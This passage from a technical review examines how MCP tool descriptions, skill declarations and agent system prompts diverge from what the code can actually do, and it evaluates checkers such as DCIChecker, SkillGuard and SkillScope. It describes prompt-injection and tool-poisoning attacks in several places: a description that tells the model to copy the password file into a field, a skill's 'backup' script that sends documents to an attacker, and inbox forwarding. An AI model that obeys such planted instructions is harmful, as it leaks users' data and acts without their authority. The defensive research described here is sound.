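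1. A direct prompt asks the model to confirm that the code is faithful to the description.
2. A reverse prompt asks it to find places where the code departs from the description.
3. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, an arbitration prompt gives the model both sets of reasons. It asks the model to examine the code and description for itself before reading them, and to separate real violations from trivial complaints.

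To test this design, the team labelled 400 real pairs of descriptions and code by hand. They also had a language model write three inconsistent versions of each of 280 consistent pairs, and a person chose the best one.

| Prompts used | Real pairs: precision | Real pairs: recall | Synthetic pairs: precision | Synthetic pairs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.88% | 47.21% | 99.23% | 91.79% |
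| Reverse only | 78.80% | 100.00% | 78.31% | 99.29% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% | 98.50% | 93.93% |

With the direct prompt, which asked for confirmation that real tools were consistent, the model missed more than half of the inconsistent ones. It caught all of them when told to find fault, but also wrongly flagged 53 consistent tools. A developer who asks a chatbot "Does this description match my code?" is using something close to the direct prompt, so a yes is weak evidence that the two match.

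The direct prompt did much better on the synthetic pairs, presumably because a fault written to illustrate a category is easier to notice than one a developer has overlooked. Real tools also needed arbitration more often than synthetic pairs, in 38% of cases compared with 13%.

The full system missed five of the inconsistent real pairs. The reverse prompt had caught every one, so the arbitration step must have overruled it each time.

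### What DCIChecker found in public servers

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 servers and found 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had a description to check. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it could check and 9.93% of the total. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

Overclaimed functionality was the largest subtype, at 35.4% of the flagged tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe what they intend a tool to do before they have built it. The four functionality subtypes together accounted for 75.2%. Undeclared side effects accounted for the other 24.8%, or about 470 tools, so the one-in-ten figure is a poor estimate of how many tools act without the user's knowledge. An overclaiming tool usually just fails at part of its job, but the trading tool's missing approval step is also an overclaim, and it could cost the user money.

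Just 183 servers, each with three or more flagged tools, accounted for 60% of the faults. In servers with more than one flagged tool, two-thirds of the flagged tools had their server's most common subtype of fault. This suggests that developers repeat habits or copy templates, so correcting one description may show them how to correct the rest.

### Recall in the test and in the full set

The 97.46% recall comes from a sample that looks very different from the servers DCIChecker examined. Shi and colleagues drew 200 of the 400 real pairs at random from those that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 from those it hadn't. Two of the authors checked each pair, and a third researcher settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged pairs were consistent, and five of the unflagged pairs were inconsistent. This gives:

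recall in the sample = 192 ÷ (192 + 5) = 97.46%

Half of the sample was flagged, compared with about one in nine of all the pairs checked. Misses occur among the unflagged pairs, which the sample greatly under-represents. If each half was a random draw, its error rate can be applied to the full set:

inconsistent pairs among the flagged = 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

inconsistent pairs among the unflagged = (17,030 − 1,907) × 5/200 ≈ 378

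recall in the full set ≈ 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

share of all pairs that are inconsistent ≈ (1,831 + 378) ÷ 17,030 ≈ 13%

DCIChecker probably missed about one inconsistent tool in six, not one in forty, so such tools are somewhat more common than its flags indicate. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five misses in a sample of 200. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.8% to 5.7%, so recall could be between 68% and 94%. Precision stays at 96% because it concerns only flagged pairs.

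The same adjustment lowers the reverse prompt's precision much more. At least 45 of its 53 false alarms must have come from the unflagged half of the sample, since the flagged half contained only eight consistent pairs. In the full set, that implies at least 3,400 false alarms and about 2,200 correct flags, so fewer than two in five flags would be right, compared with almost four in five in the test. Arbitration removes nearly all of those false alarms but also dismisses a few real faults.

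Shi and colleagues also compared DCIChecker with other tools on the 197 inconsistent real pairs. DCIChecker found 192, their reconstruction of an earlier system called MCPDiff found 90, and two security scanners made for MCP servers found 50 and 21. This comparison favors DCIChecker, because 192 of the pairs were in the sample only because it had flagged them. The other five are too few to show whether another tool is good at finding inconsistencies that DCIChecker misses. The comparison on synthetic pairs is fairer. DCIChecker found 263 of those 280 pairs, and the reconstructed MCPDiff found 112. DCIChecker did worst on the ambiguity subtype, where it found 26 of 40.

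### MCPDiff and the difference between marketplaces

In February 2026, Li and colleagues published MCPDiff, which scores a whole server instead of each tool. MCPDiff parses the server's code, finds the functions that no other function calls, and follows the calls from each one. A language model summarises what each chain of calls does and the features described in the server's README and manifest. MCPDiff turns both sets of summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares them to calculate how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

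If a server has ten features and the README mentions seven, its coverage is 70%, which MCPDiff classes as a partial match. If the README also advertises three features that don't exist, the score stays the same, because Li and colleagues were looking for concealed functions and chose to ignore overclaims. Overclaims were the largest subtype in DCIChecker's results.

| Match level | Coverage | Servers |
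|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 5,303 (52%) |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 (35%) |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 (11%) |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 (3%) |

The last two levels, which Li and colleagues regard as substantial mismatches, make up about 13% of the 10,240 servers. The similarity to DCIChecker's adjusted 13% is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of tools with any inconsistency, including overclaims, rather than the share of servers with poor coverage.

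The paper reports no precision or recall for MCPDiff, and MCPDiff's scores have two weaknesses as a measure of what misleads a model. First, the model normally receives the tool descriptions, not the README. Li and colleagues found that the documentation of longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage service, left out the functions that submit and cancel orders. A user reading it might not expect the server to trade, but the model could still learn about those functions from their own descriptions. Second, coverage treats all features alike, so a server with ten functions, one of them an undocumented way to place orders, would score 90% and count as mostly matching.

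The results differed between the three marketplaces from which Li and colleagues collected servers. These shares come from their counts:

| Marketplace | Servers | Full match | Partial match | Rare match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP World | 5,819 | 48.8% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| MCP Market | 3,545 | 50.4% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| Smithery | 3,357 | 56.6% | 11.5% | 2.1% |

The combined share of partial and rare matches was about twice as high in MCP Market as in MCP World. Smithery had the smallest share of rare matches, although Li and colleagues credit MCP World with keeping severe mismatches to a minimum. The counts aren't enough to determine whether any marketplace vets its servers better, because each may attract a different mix of servers. The marketplace counts add up to more than 10,240, so some servers must appear in more than one marketplace.

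Popularity was not a reliable sign of good documentation either. Full matches fell from 53.5% among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29% among those with 1,000 to 9,999. Rare matches fell from 3.5% in the least popular group to none in the most popular, though that group had only 19 servers. Popular servers may have more features that a README can omit.

### Read-only and destructive hints

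MCP does let a developer describe a tool's effects in a form that software can read without interpreting prose. Since March 2025, a tool can carry annotations that answer four yes-or-no questions. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains what they mean and what a program should assume if the developer leaves them out:

| Annotation | Question | Assumed answer |
|---|---|---|
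| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive and not just additions? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes |

The host, the program that runs the model and connects it to tools, can use the answers to decide when to interrupt the user. It might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. The default answers are cautious, so a tool whose developer gives no answers should get the strictest treatment.

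Annotations are declarations by the developer, like an Android manifest, but MCP, unlike Android, does not enforce them. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The weather tool's developer might mistakenly declare it read-only, thinking of it as a lookup and forgetting that it writes to a history and a profile.

When the annotations were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the designers called every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification (2025), clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" unless they come from trusted servers, but there is no equally strict rule for deciding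 which servers to trust. According to the blog post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

Developers often leave the annotations out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. Of these tools, 74% had at least one annotation, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every annotation on them. Among the remaining tools, 47% had none. Developers marked only 3.1% of all the tools as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov didn't run the tools, so they couldn't determine how many of the annotations were true.

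*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced an ordinary tool call through 41 open-source hosts and kits for building them, and found that the destructive hint made no difference in 39. Seven of these asked the user before ordinary calls regardless of the hint, and 32 had no approval step by default. Of the other two, OpenAI's Codex CLI decides whether to ask based on the annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. Under an earlier statement of MCP's safety principles (Model Context Protocol, 2025), hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool.

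Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host followed the cautious defaults and asked the user for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. They paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of 25 applications. Under current settings, the tool could run without any enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. Under the cautious defaults, this would fall to 5.4%. In those remaining pairs, the tool's annotations marked it as safe although the researchers' coders had judged it destructive, which is the simplest kind of inconsistency between description and code. Including tools that the researchers' search had missed raised the 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

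Under the rule, users would also have to approve many more harmless calls. For tools that the search picked out but the coders judged harmless, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who get that many unnecessary requests may stop reading them, as Felt and colleagues feared with needless Android permissions. Honest server developers have a reason to fill in annotations accurately, since doing so would prevent many of these requests.

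The blog post advises developers to use network controls or sandboxing when they need a guarantee. It adds that a tool's annotations can't show what becomes possible when the tool is combined with others. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone but becomes dangerous alongside one that reads web pages and another that can send data out. An attacker could then put instructions on a web page that lead the model to find private messages and send them out.

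### Honest drift and tool poisoning

A tool's description can be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. A developer may add a feature and forget to update the text, or describe a feature and never finish it. Shi and colleagues did not judge the motives of the developers whose tools they flagged, and the code often wouldn't reveal those motives. For example, one tool in their study was described as repeating a message, but it also returned a secret key from the server's settings. This might have been an attack, or a test that somebody forgot to remove.

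Tool poisoning is a deliberate attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term and showed that such attacks can make a model leak sensitive data or take unauthorised actions. For example, a currency converter's description might tell the model to first read the user's password file and copy it into a field called "reference". The model may follow this instruction because it receives the description with its other instructions, and the user may never see the text.

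A consistency check could pass this tool because its code converts currency and takes a reference, as its description states. The harm comes from what the description leads the model to do with a different tool, the one that reads files. Detecting it requires looking for text that gives the model instructions unrelated to the tool's job. Conversely, a scanner that looks only for hidden instructions would pass the weather tool, whose description contains none.

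An attacker can also pair a harmless description with code that steals data. DCIChecker is designed to catch this, but it relies on a language model that reads the attacker's description and code. A comment claiming that an upload is part of the documented service might influence the arbitration step. The test sample came from ordinary public servers, so DCIChecker's 96% precision and estimated 83% recall are weak evidence of how it would perform against someone trying to fool it.

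The programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog how a tool that looks safe when a user approves it can, within a week, be sending the user's passwords for other services to an attacker. He also describes a malicious server that intercepts calls meant for a trusted one. Checking the trusted server's description and code would not reveal this attack.

A server's developer has both the tool descriptions and the code, and can run a check like DCIChecker before each release. Someone who connects an agent to another company's remote server usually has only the descriptions. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 9,234 of the 18,688 servers in the registry offered a remote connection, and the operators of those servers can change the code without changing the descriptions.

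## Declared tools and actual reach in agent skills

Unlike a remote MCP server, an agent skill is a folder on the user's computer. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions in prose. The skill's author can add scripts, reference documents and other files.

When an agent starts, it reads only the name and description in the header of each installed skill. If a description fits the user's task, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens scripts and other files only when it needs them. The model therefore chooses a skill much as it chooses a tool, from a description of at most 1,024 characters.

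A skill relies entirely on the agent's access. Its instructions direct the agent, and its scripts run with whatever files, passwords and network connections the agent already has. Pandey and colleagues give an invented example of a skill that uploads reports. Its instructions tell the agent to run a Python script that reads a report from the disk, takes a secret key from the computer's settings and sends the report to an outside service. A user who installs this skill approves only copying its folder.

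### A field that removes prompts

The optional "allowed-tools" field in the header looks like a list of permissions. In it, the skill's author names tools that are "pre-approved to run". The specification's example lists two commands, git and jq, and the tool for reading files. The field is marked as experimental, and agents may support it differently. When the specification came out, Simon Willison (2025) liked how short it was but also called it "quite heavily under-specified".

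Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the field lets Claude use the listed tools without asking the user for approval while a skill is in use. Every other tool remains available, subject to the user's usual settings. The approval ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation.

The allowed-tools field determines which tools the agent can use without asking. Unlike an Android manifest, it sets no upper limit on access. If a skill's author deletes a tool from the field, the agent can still use it but may have to ask first.

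A skill's author decides which permission prompts Claude Code skips, using the `allowed-tools` field. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access to tools, and advises users to read the field before they run Claude Code in a repository that contains skills. Claude Code applies the field even in automated runs in folders the user has never marked as trusted. An organisation can configure Claude Code to ignore the field in project and personal skills.

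Claude Code also has a "disallowed-tools" field, which does remove tools while a skill is in use. It would be a better basis for least privilege, but it isn't part of the common specification, so a skill's author can't count on other agents to enforce it.

### What 770 declarations left out

Pandey and colleagues compared the allowed-tools field with the contents of skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. They scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular skills and those nobody used. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. Half of the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access passwords or keys.

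Few authors had declared anything. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared those lists with the scanner's findings for five classes of capability that both could express:

| The author's list | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches what the skill can do | 166 | 22% |
| Only leaves things out | 300 | 39% |
| Only includes things the skill doesn't use | 147 | 19% |
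| Does both | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 skills (59%) under-declared and 304 (39%) over-declared. Skill authors mostly left out shell commands and network access, and mostly over-declared file reading. This is probably because file reading has its own obviously named tool, while a network request may be one line inside a script.

Authors declared tools more often on the ClawHub marketplace than on the skillsmp marketplace (17.7% versus 9.9%), but a larger share of the ClawHub lists left something out (88% versus 31%).

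### Why skill authors leave things out

Pandey and colleagues contrast these results with phone apps, whose developers tend to request too many permissions. They attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android developer who forgets a permission finds out when the app fails, and adds it. An unneeded permission causes no failure, so it can stay in the manifest for years. Ordinary testing had already removed most under-declaration from the apps Felt and colleagues studied. A skill works whether or not its author lists the shell, so testing doesn't reveal the omission.

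This explanation is convincing, but "under-declared" is harsh for some of these lists. The field is for tools the author wants to pre-approve, and the specification doesn't require a complete list of capabilities. An author who lists file reading but leaves out the shell, so that the user has to approve each command, is using the field carefully, yet the study counts that list as under-declared. Its 59% figure is good evidence that reviewers can't rely on the field to learn what a skill can do, but much weaker evidence that authors are careless or hiding something.

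Shell access also makes it harder to compare declared tools with actual reach. An author who pre-approves every shell command has in effect pre-approved anything a script can do, including network requests. If declaring the shell counted as declaring network access, some of the under-declared lists might count as accurate.

ClawHub accounts for about three-quarters of the under-declaring skills, so the reversal comes largely from one marketplace. On skillsmp, about 118 skills under-declared and about 264 did not. At most 166 of those 264 can be exact matches, so at least about 98 must have only over-declared. Any skills that both under-declared and over-declared would add to the over-declaring total. The published totals therefore don't show which error is more common on skillsmp.

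### What each error does

If the report uploader lists only the tool for reading files, a reviewer who trusts the list will think the skill is harmless. But the agent still needs approval to run the script, so the omission doesn't give the skill any extra permissions.

Suppose a skill that contains only advice on writing style declares the shell as one of its tools. The agent can then run shell commands without asking the user while the skill is in use, even though the skill doesn't need them. If a web page or document in the same turn contains an attacker's instructions, the user has lost a chance to stop the agent from following them. Only over-declaration changes what the agent may do, though it is the less common error in the study.

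According to Anthropic, the remaining prompts go to the user in Claude Code's Manual mode, but in auto mode a classifier reviews the actions instead. If a skill declares fewer tools than it uses, its safety in auto mode then depends on the classifier's judgment.

An author has no way to accurately declare a skill's use of passwords and keys, because the field lists tools, and reading a secret key is an action a script takes while running, not a tool. The author can describe what the skill needs in the header's free-text "compatibility" field, but a program can't reliably compare that description with code. Pandey and colleagues left passwords and the computer's settings out of the comparison, because otherwise every skill that used them would have counted as under-declared.

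This gap matters because 397 of the skills could both read passwords or keys and send data over the network. Most of them probably have a good reason, since a skill that uses an online service needs a key for it, but a reviewer would still want to know which skills can do both. In August 2026, four proposals to add fields for credentials, capabilities or permissions were open in the standard's repository.

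### How far to trust the counts

Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, a conflict of interest the researchers disclose. Nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner. Its instructions are proprietary, and the researchers have not released the scans or the skills, so others can't repeat the study.

The count of skills that declare tools is fairly reliable because it only requires reading the header. The counts of skills that under-declare or over-declare depend on how a model labeled what each skill can do. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, labeled most listings in free text, and the team later sorted 70 of those labels into 11 groups. If the model wrongly lists shell access, a skill with an accurate declaration is counted as under-declaring. The researchers read 140 skills in full to look for missed threats, but this tested the scanner's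 verdicts on malice, not its list of capabilities.

The team also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Of those that declared tools, 91 used at least one of the five classes of capability, and 54 of the 91 used an undeclared one. This supports the general finding only weakly, because most skills ran once, with no comparison run without the skill. In the few comparisons the team did make, the agent used the shell every time even without the skill.

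Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces generate a list of each skill's capabilities from its files, instead of relying on its author, and tie that list to the version they inspected. The researchers did not build such a system.

### SkillGuard and a manifest that binds

Another remedy is to enforce the declaration. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, does this for MCP servers, using a manifest modelled on Android's and software that restricts each server to what its manifest declares. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to skills in *SkillGuard*. They argue that server permissions don't cover the instructions a skill gives the agent or the work it passes to other skills.

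A SkillGuard manifest lists permissions from a fixed vocabulary that covers 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups, including files, web pages, hardware and secrets such as keys. This lets an author declare access that allowed-tools cannot express. Each entry allows an action, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation. It can also set limits, such as allowing access only to files in the current project.

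SkillGuard runs outside the model and intercepts each tool call before it executes. It works out which permission the call needs and looks for it in the manifest. Shell commands need an extra step because one command can start a script that does almost anything. A small agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to and infers the permissions they need. SkillGuard checks each of these against the manifest, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

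In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an added instruction to run a "backup" script that sent the document to an attacker's server. The manifest allowed the skill to read files but not to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

#### What the 99.93% measures

Pan and colleagues report that their vocabulary covers 99.93% of protected objects. They took 20 skills from each of 63 marketplace categories, 1,260 in all. Two researchers read the skills and recorded every object, such as a file or a web page, that the agent was explicitly told to act on. They found no such objects in 476 skills. The other 784 contained 1,408 mentions, and all but one fitted the vocabulary.

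This shows that the vocabulary covers nearly everything skills request, which isn't very surprising with categories as broad as "file" and "external API". The result doesn't measure whether anyone can write an accurate manifest or whether a manifest stops attacks.

#### Who wrote the manifests

For the attack tests, the team used 50 cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions. Two of the researchers read the safe version of each skill, ran it if necessary, and independently wrote its manifest. They agreed closely and settled the remaining differences by discussion. The manifests contain 171 entries, an average of 7.4 per skill. That implies about 23 manifests, so some of the 50 cases must share one.

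The tests therefore cover a favourable case, in which careful people describe a clean skill in a manifest and an attacker then changes the skill but not the manifest. An attacker who publishes their own skill would also write its manifest, and could request permission to post data to the web. A user or reviewer would then have to notice that a document editor doesn't need that permission, which is the comparison WHYPER made for Android apps.

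Ordinary authors would also write worse manifests than two security researchers. Once manifests are enforced, a missing permission breaks the skill, so an author in a hurry may add every permission the skill might need. Enforcement could therefore lead to the same over-requesting that Felt and colleagues found on Android.

#### What enforcement achieved and cost

The team ran the attacks on three agents, each using one of its maker's smaller models. "Contextual" attacks blend into the skill's instructions, as the backup script does, while "obvious" ones don't. SkillGuard approved every request for a declared permission because there were no users to ask. The table shows how many attacks succeeded without and with SkillGuard.

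| Agent | Contextual attacks | Obvious attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

The success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for contextual attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. These averages combine results from agents that behaved very differently. Claude Code rarely carried out the attacks in the first place, partly because it was more cautious and partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks. Gemini CLI accounted for 27 of the 31 contextual attacks that still succeeded.

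Codex CLI benefited most but also lost the most legitimate tasks, failing eight of the 40 it had completed before. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease and attribute such losses to permissions missing from the manifests. If two researchers working from a clean skill leave out permissions it needs, ordinary authors will probably do so more often. The task figures also come from runs that included contextual attacks, so they don't show exactly how much SkillGuard would disrupt an untampered skill.

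SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens, the units of text by which model use is priced. With it, Codex CLI took 92% longer on average and Gemini CLI 42% longer, because both tended to look for another way after a refusal. Claude Code took 43% less time because it usually stopped.

#### Attacks that need no new permission

In another test, an attacker instructed an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, supposedly for monitoring. The skill's manifest already allowed it to send email, so SkillGuard let the instruction through. In a third test, the instruction was to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same permissions as any other edit.

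Pan and colleagues propose narrower permissions that name the web domains a skill may contact. This would help if a script sent data to an unfamiliar server. It wouldn't stop the email attack, because the forwarded messages go through the same email service as legitimate ones. SkillGuard would need to limit recipients, but a skill's author can't know whom a user will want to email.

### SkillScope and the user's request

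The user does know. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, judge each action by whether the user's current request calls for it.

The main example is a skill that helps with software repositories. One user asks it to analyse a repository, include details of the computer's setup and synchronise the report with a server, so the skill has to collect those details and send the report. A second user asks the same skill, with the same description, only for a local summary of recent risky changes. If the skill still reads files that contain secret keys, looks through the user's recent commands and sends the report out, it has gone beyond the request.

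SkillScope considers an action over-privileged under this condition:

over-privileged = sensitive action and (not authorised by the request or not needed for it)

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is authorised if the user's request covers what it does, the data it uses and where the data goes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can do what the user asked without it.

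The check has three steps:

1. SkillScope draws a graph of the steps in the instructions and the operations in the scripts. A language model compares each action with the skill's description and keeps the doubtful ones.
2. For each doubtful action, a model writes requests that should lead the agent to it. SkillScope runs each request twice in a sandbox, once normally and once with the action removed. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.
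3. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only when a request calls for it.

SkillScope still uses the description in the first step. If it concludes too early that an action fits, it never tests the action against a request. This rarely happened in the team's evaluation, where the first step kept 281 of 289 over-privileged actions for that test.

#### What SkillScope found

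Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which contained over-privileged actions. SkillScope flagged 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the other 100, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%. MalSkills, the best of six existing scanners, caught 86 and wrongly flagged 12. These scanners were mostly built to find malicious skills, so they were at a disadvantage on this task.

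The team then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or about one in ten. They checked 300 of these by hand and estimated that 94% of the flags were correct. At the false-alarm rate from the smaller test, more than half of the flags would have been wrong, so the clean skills in that test were probably harder to classify than average. The hand check covered only flagged skills, so recall in the larger collection is unknown.

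In 5,092 of the 6,590 skills, the over-privileged actions came from the instructions alone. A tool that analyzes only code would have missed them.

In the labelled set, SkillScope found 472 cases of an action that went beyond a particular request. Rewriting the skills reduced these to 54, a drop of 88.56%, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks. When the offending actions were deleted instead, it completed only 144, because many of those actions were necessary for other requests.

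SkillScope's restrictions are weaker than SkillGuard's in one respect. SkillScope adds conditions to the skill's instructions and relies on the model to follow them, while SkillGuard uses a mechanism outside the model to block calls. Wu and colleagues found that the agent sometimes overlooked a condition in the middle of a complicated skill. Thirteen of the 95 rewritten skills still performed over-privileged actions.

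### Description, manifest or request

No study has tested all three standards on the same skills. The next table shows how each standard should handle five cases, based on how that standard works. The fourth and fifth cases are invented.

| Case | Description | Binding manifest | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill described as tracking work sessions locally also sends its report to a Telegram account | Catches it | Blocks it, unless the author declared network access | Catches it, if the user only asked to see the report |
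| An email skill forwards the whole inbox | Probably misses it, since the skill is for sending email | Misses it | Catches it |
| The repository assistant uploads a report when the user wanted a local summary | Misses it, if the description mentions synchronising | Misses it, if the author declared network access | Catches it |
| A document skill saves a backup copy before editing | Accepts it, if the description mentions backups | Accepts it, if the author declared writing files | May wrongly flag it, because the edit succeeds without a backup |
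| The user asks for a report to be synchronised, and the skill's author controls the server | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The first case is a skill that Wu and colleagues found on a marketplace. A reviewer could have noticed from its description that something was wrong, without knowing what any user would ask for. Descriptions are less useful for skills with several functions. If the repository assistant's description mentions both summaries and synchronising, the upload matches it whether or not the user wanted one.

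A manifest has a similar weakness because it also covers everything the skill might ever do. But software can enforce a manifest even when an attacker has persuaded the model to do something else. An accurate manifest for the document skill stopped the backup script from sending the file, although the agent would have allowed it.

The user's request is the most precise standard, but SkillScope's test of necessity can be too strict, because the immediate task can succeed without sensible precautions such as the backup copy in the fourth case or running a program's tests before publishing a change. Requests can also be too vague to help. "Sort out my inbox" doesn't make clear whether an agent may delete old messages, so a model has to guess what the user meant.

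A skill's author writes it without seeing the user's request. SkillScope therefore generates requests from the skill's own steps, and 7,033 of the 16,743 requests it generated for the marketplace skills led to an over-privileged action. But if a skill uploads its reports for no good reason, the model may write a request for the upload, which then counts as authorised. The 95% recall on the labelled skills suggests that other requests usually expose the problem, but a skill author who knows what users are likely to ask could write better requests.

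## Checking a system prompt against an agent's tools before release

The developer of a whole agent also works without seeing users' requests, but can compare the system prompt with the tools while both are still easy to change. The developer looks in the system prompt for a sentence that explains each thing the agent can do, as WHYPER did for Android apps.

### An agent for order questions

In an invented example, an online shop is building a support agent with this system prompt:

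> You are a support assistant for our shop. Answer customers' questions about their orders, and use the help pages for questions about delivery and returns. Draft replies for staff to check and send.

The agent has six tools. The developer first lists what each tool lets the agent do, then looks in the prompt for a reason for it.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Words that explain it |
|---|---|---|
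| Order lookup | Read any order, including the buyer's name and address | "questions about their orders", which covers only the customer's own |
| Help search | Read the shop's help pages | "use the help pages" |
| Draft reply | Save a draft where staff can see it | "Draft replies for staff" |
| Send email | Send any text to any address | None, since staff send the replies |
| Issue refund | Pay back any amount on any order | None |
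| Shell | Run any command, and so read and change files, use the network and read stored passwords | None |

Half of the tools have no explanation. Listing capabilities instead of whole tools also reveals a problem with order lookup. The prompt covers the customer's own orders, but the tool accepts any order number, so someone who enters a neighbour's order number might get the neighbour's address.

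*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the authority of the person making a request from that of the company running the agent, and notes that a company may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. Here the lookup tool uses the shop's access to every order on behalf of a customer entitled to see only a few. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

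### Three repairs

The shell is the easiest case. The developer added it for testing and forgot about it, so it should be removed. It should also be the first tool removed, because removing the others achieves little while the shell remains. For example, if the computer stores the password for the shop's mail account, the agent can send email with a shell command even without an email tool.

The email tool turns out to be for telling staff that a draft is waiting. The developer can narrow it so that it only sends a fixed notice to the support team and has no recipient field. Order lookup needs narrowing too. Taking the customer's identity from the login instead of from the model limits the tool to that customer's orders.

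Fixing a tool's inputs in this way can matter as much as removing a tool. If an agent may send money, an attacker only has to get it to change the recipient. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system that checks each tool call against the user's request. When they switched off its checks on inputs such as recipients, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0% in a test with Llama 3.3-70B. In another test, a plain list of permitted tools stopped only 31 of 285 unauthorised calls, although the researchers had designed many of those calls to misuse a permitted tool.

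The refund tool needs a different fix. The shop does want the agent to refund small orders when a parcel goes missing, but the developer never wrote this down. The developer adds this to the prompt: "If the carrier has marked a parcel as lost, you may refund the order, up to £30." The tool still pays any amount on any order, so the £30 limit has to go into its code as well.

The new sentence also raises the reverse question of whether the agent can find out that the carrier has marked a parcel as lost. Barke and Murali describe a similar gap, in which a prompt tells an agent to issue refunds but the agent has no tool for checking whether the returned item has arrived. They want a checker to test that the refund amount is more than zero and no more than the order total. It should also look for any way the agent could issue a refund before establishing that the order exists, the item has come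 back and the amount is allowed. A warning would mean that the setup permits a bad refund, even if the agent has never made one.

The same warning can therefore have three causes: a tool left in by mistake, a tool that is too broad, or a sentence missing from the prompt. Only the developer knows which applies. The developer should consider removing or narrowing the tool before correcting the prompt, because correcting the prompt leaves the agent as powerful as before.

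### Prompts and tools that defeat the comparison

If the prompt had been "Help customers with whatever they need," the check would not help the developer. A lenient checker would accept the refund and email tools, and perhaps the shell, because a customer might need almost anything. A strict checker would flag all six tools because the prompt names none of their functions.

The best response is to report the vague prompt as a fault in itself. Barke and Murali single out instructions like "resolve the issue", which don't specify which tools the agent may use or what needs approval. A checker could require the developer to name both an action and the thing it acts on. ToolFence similarly instructs its own model that a user who mentions a hotel hasn't authorised a reservation, and that a request to book a flight doesn't authorise booking a hotel. By that standard, the shop's original mention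 of "questions about delivery and returns" does not explain a tool that pays refunds.

Some agents, such as coding agents and personal assistants, have a broad job. They may need most of their tools for one user or another, and a more precise prompt would only make them less useful. Comparing the prompt with the tools can rule out very little for these agents, so the developer has to rely more on checking each request as it comes, as SkillScope and ToolFence do.

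A shell is hard to check even when the prompt is precise. If the shop's agent had to run a nightly export script, a sentence about the script would explain the shell, and the shell's other capabilities would pass the check too. The checker should list everything the shell can reach and look for a reason for each item. When reasons are missing, as they usually will be, the developer can replace the shell with a tool that runs only the export script. If the agent does need a shell, the developer can restrict the files, network addresses and passwords available to it, and compare those limits with the prompt.

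A developer can also stop the checker's warnings by adding "You can also handle email, refunds and technical tasks" to the system prompt. This resembles the torch developer's invented line about flashing when a contact calls, but a system prompt, unlike an app's store description, affects what the software does. The developer may end up with an agent that sends email and issues refunds, and has a good chance of noticing this in testing. An honest developer therefore has a practical reason not to pad the prompt.

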